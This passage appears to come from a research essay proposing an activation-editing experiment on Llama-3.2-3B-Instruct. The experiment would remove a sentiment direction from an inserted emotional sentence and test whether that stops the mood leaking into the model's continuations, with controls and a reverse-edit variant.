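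Sofroniew and colleagues found that training Sonnet 4.5 to be an assistant strengthened signals such as "brooding" and "gloomy" just before the model's replies and weakened signals such as "playful" and "spiteful". The changes were very similar for neutral and emotionally challenging prompts (correlation 0.90). A change that affects all prompts equally would mostly cancel out of the leak rate. To explain why tuned and base models leak at different rates, researchers would have to show that training specifically changes the response to an irrelevant emotional sentence.

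### An experiment on the whole chain

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct is the obvious model for testing the full explanation. Researchers have detected emotion inside it, steered it and measured its leak rate, but in three separate studies. An experiment that removes the sentiment signal at the inserted sentence and then measures the leak rate again is still missing.

Researchers would begin by finding the sentiment direction from sentences outside HEXL and AEXL, preferably ones that people had labelled, so that the tweet classifier didn't choose the direction as well as score the result. They would then run each test prompt and edit the activations of every token in the inserted sentence, including its full stop:

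h′ = h − (h · v − m) v

Here *h* is the token's activations at one layer, *v* is the sentiment direction at that layer, scaled to length 1, and *m* is the average value of h · v in neutral insertions. If a token in the phone-call sentence has a value of −3 along the sentiment direction and neutral insertions average 0.5, the edit changes that value to 0.5 and leaves the rest of the token's activations unchanged. The researchers would have to repeat the edit at every layer, because later layers could otherwise rebuild the negative signal from the remaining information about the call.

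The model would then continue the opening as before, and the same classifier would score the result. AEXL is the better test set for this because its 400 comparisons can reveal smaller changes. If the sentiment direction accounts for all the leakage, an edited emotional sentence should raise the inserted sentiment no more often than a neutral sentence does.

Removing a random direction would show whether editing alone disrupts the model. The researchers should also check that the model can still answer a question about what the woman received. If it can't say that she received a phone call, the edit removed content along with mood. Removing only the mood seems feasible. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), steering an image-reading model with emotion vectors changed its judgement of emotion for 47% of the images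 but of gender for only 2%.

The reverse edit would avoid the problem of steering strength. Researchers could copy the sentiment value from the angry phone call, at its natural size, into the neutral sentence about the watch. If the continuation became more negative, that small signal would be enough to cause leakage.

If removing the signal left the leak rate unchanged, the mood might be reaching the continuation through content, since the phone call could suggest a quarrel and the quarrel a secret. Alternatively, the model might encode mood in several directions, or other parts of the model might compensate for the edit, as Tigges and colleagues warn can happen. A clear fall in the leak rate would therefore be easier to interpret than no change.
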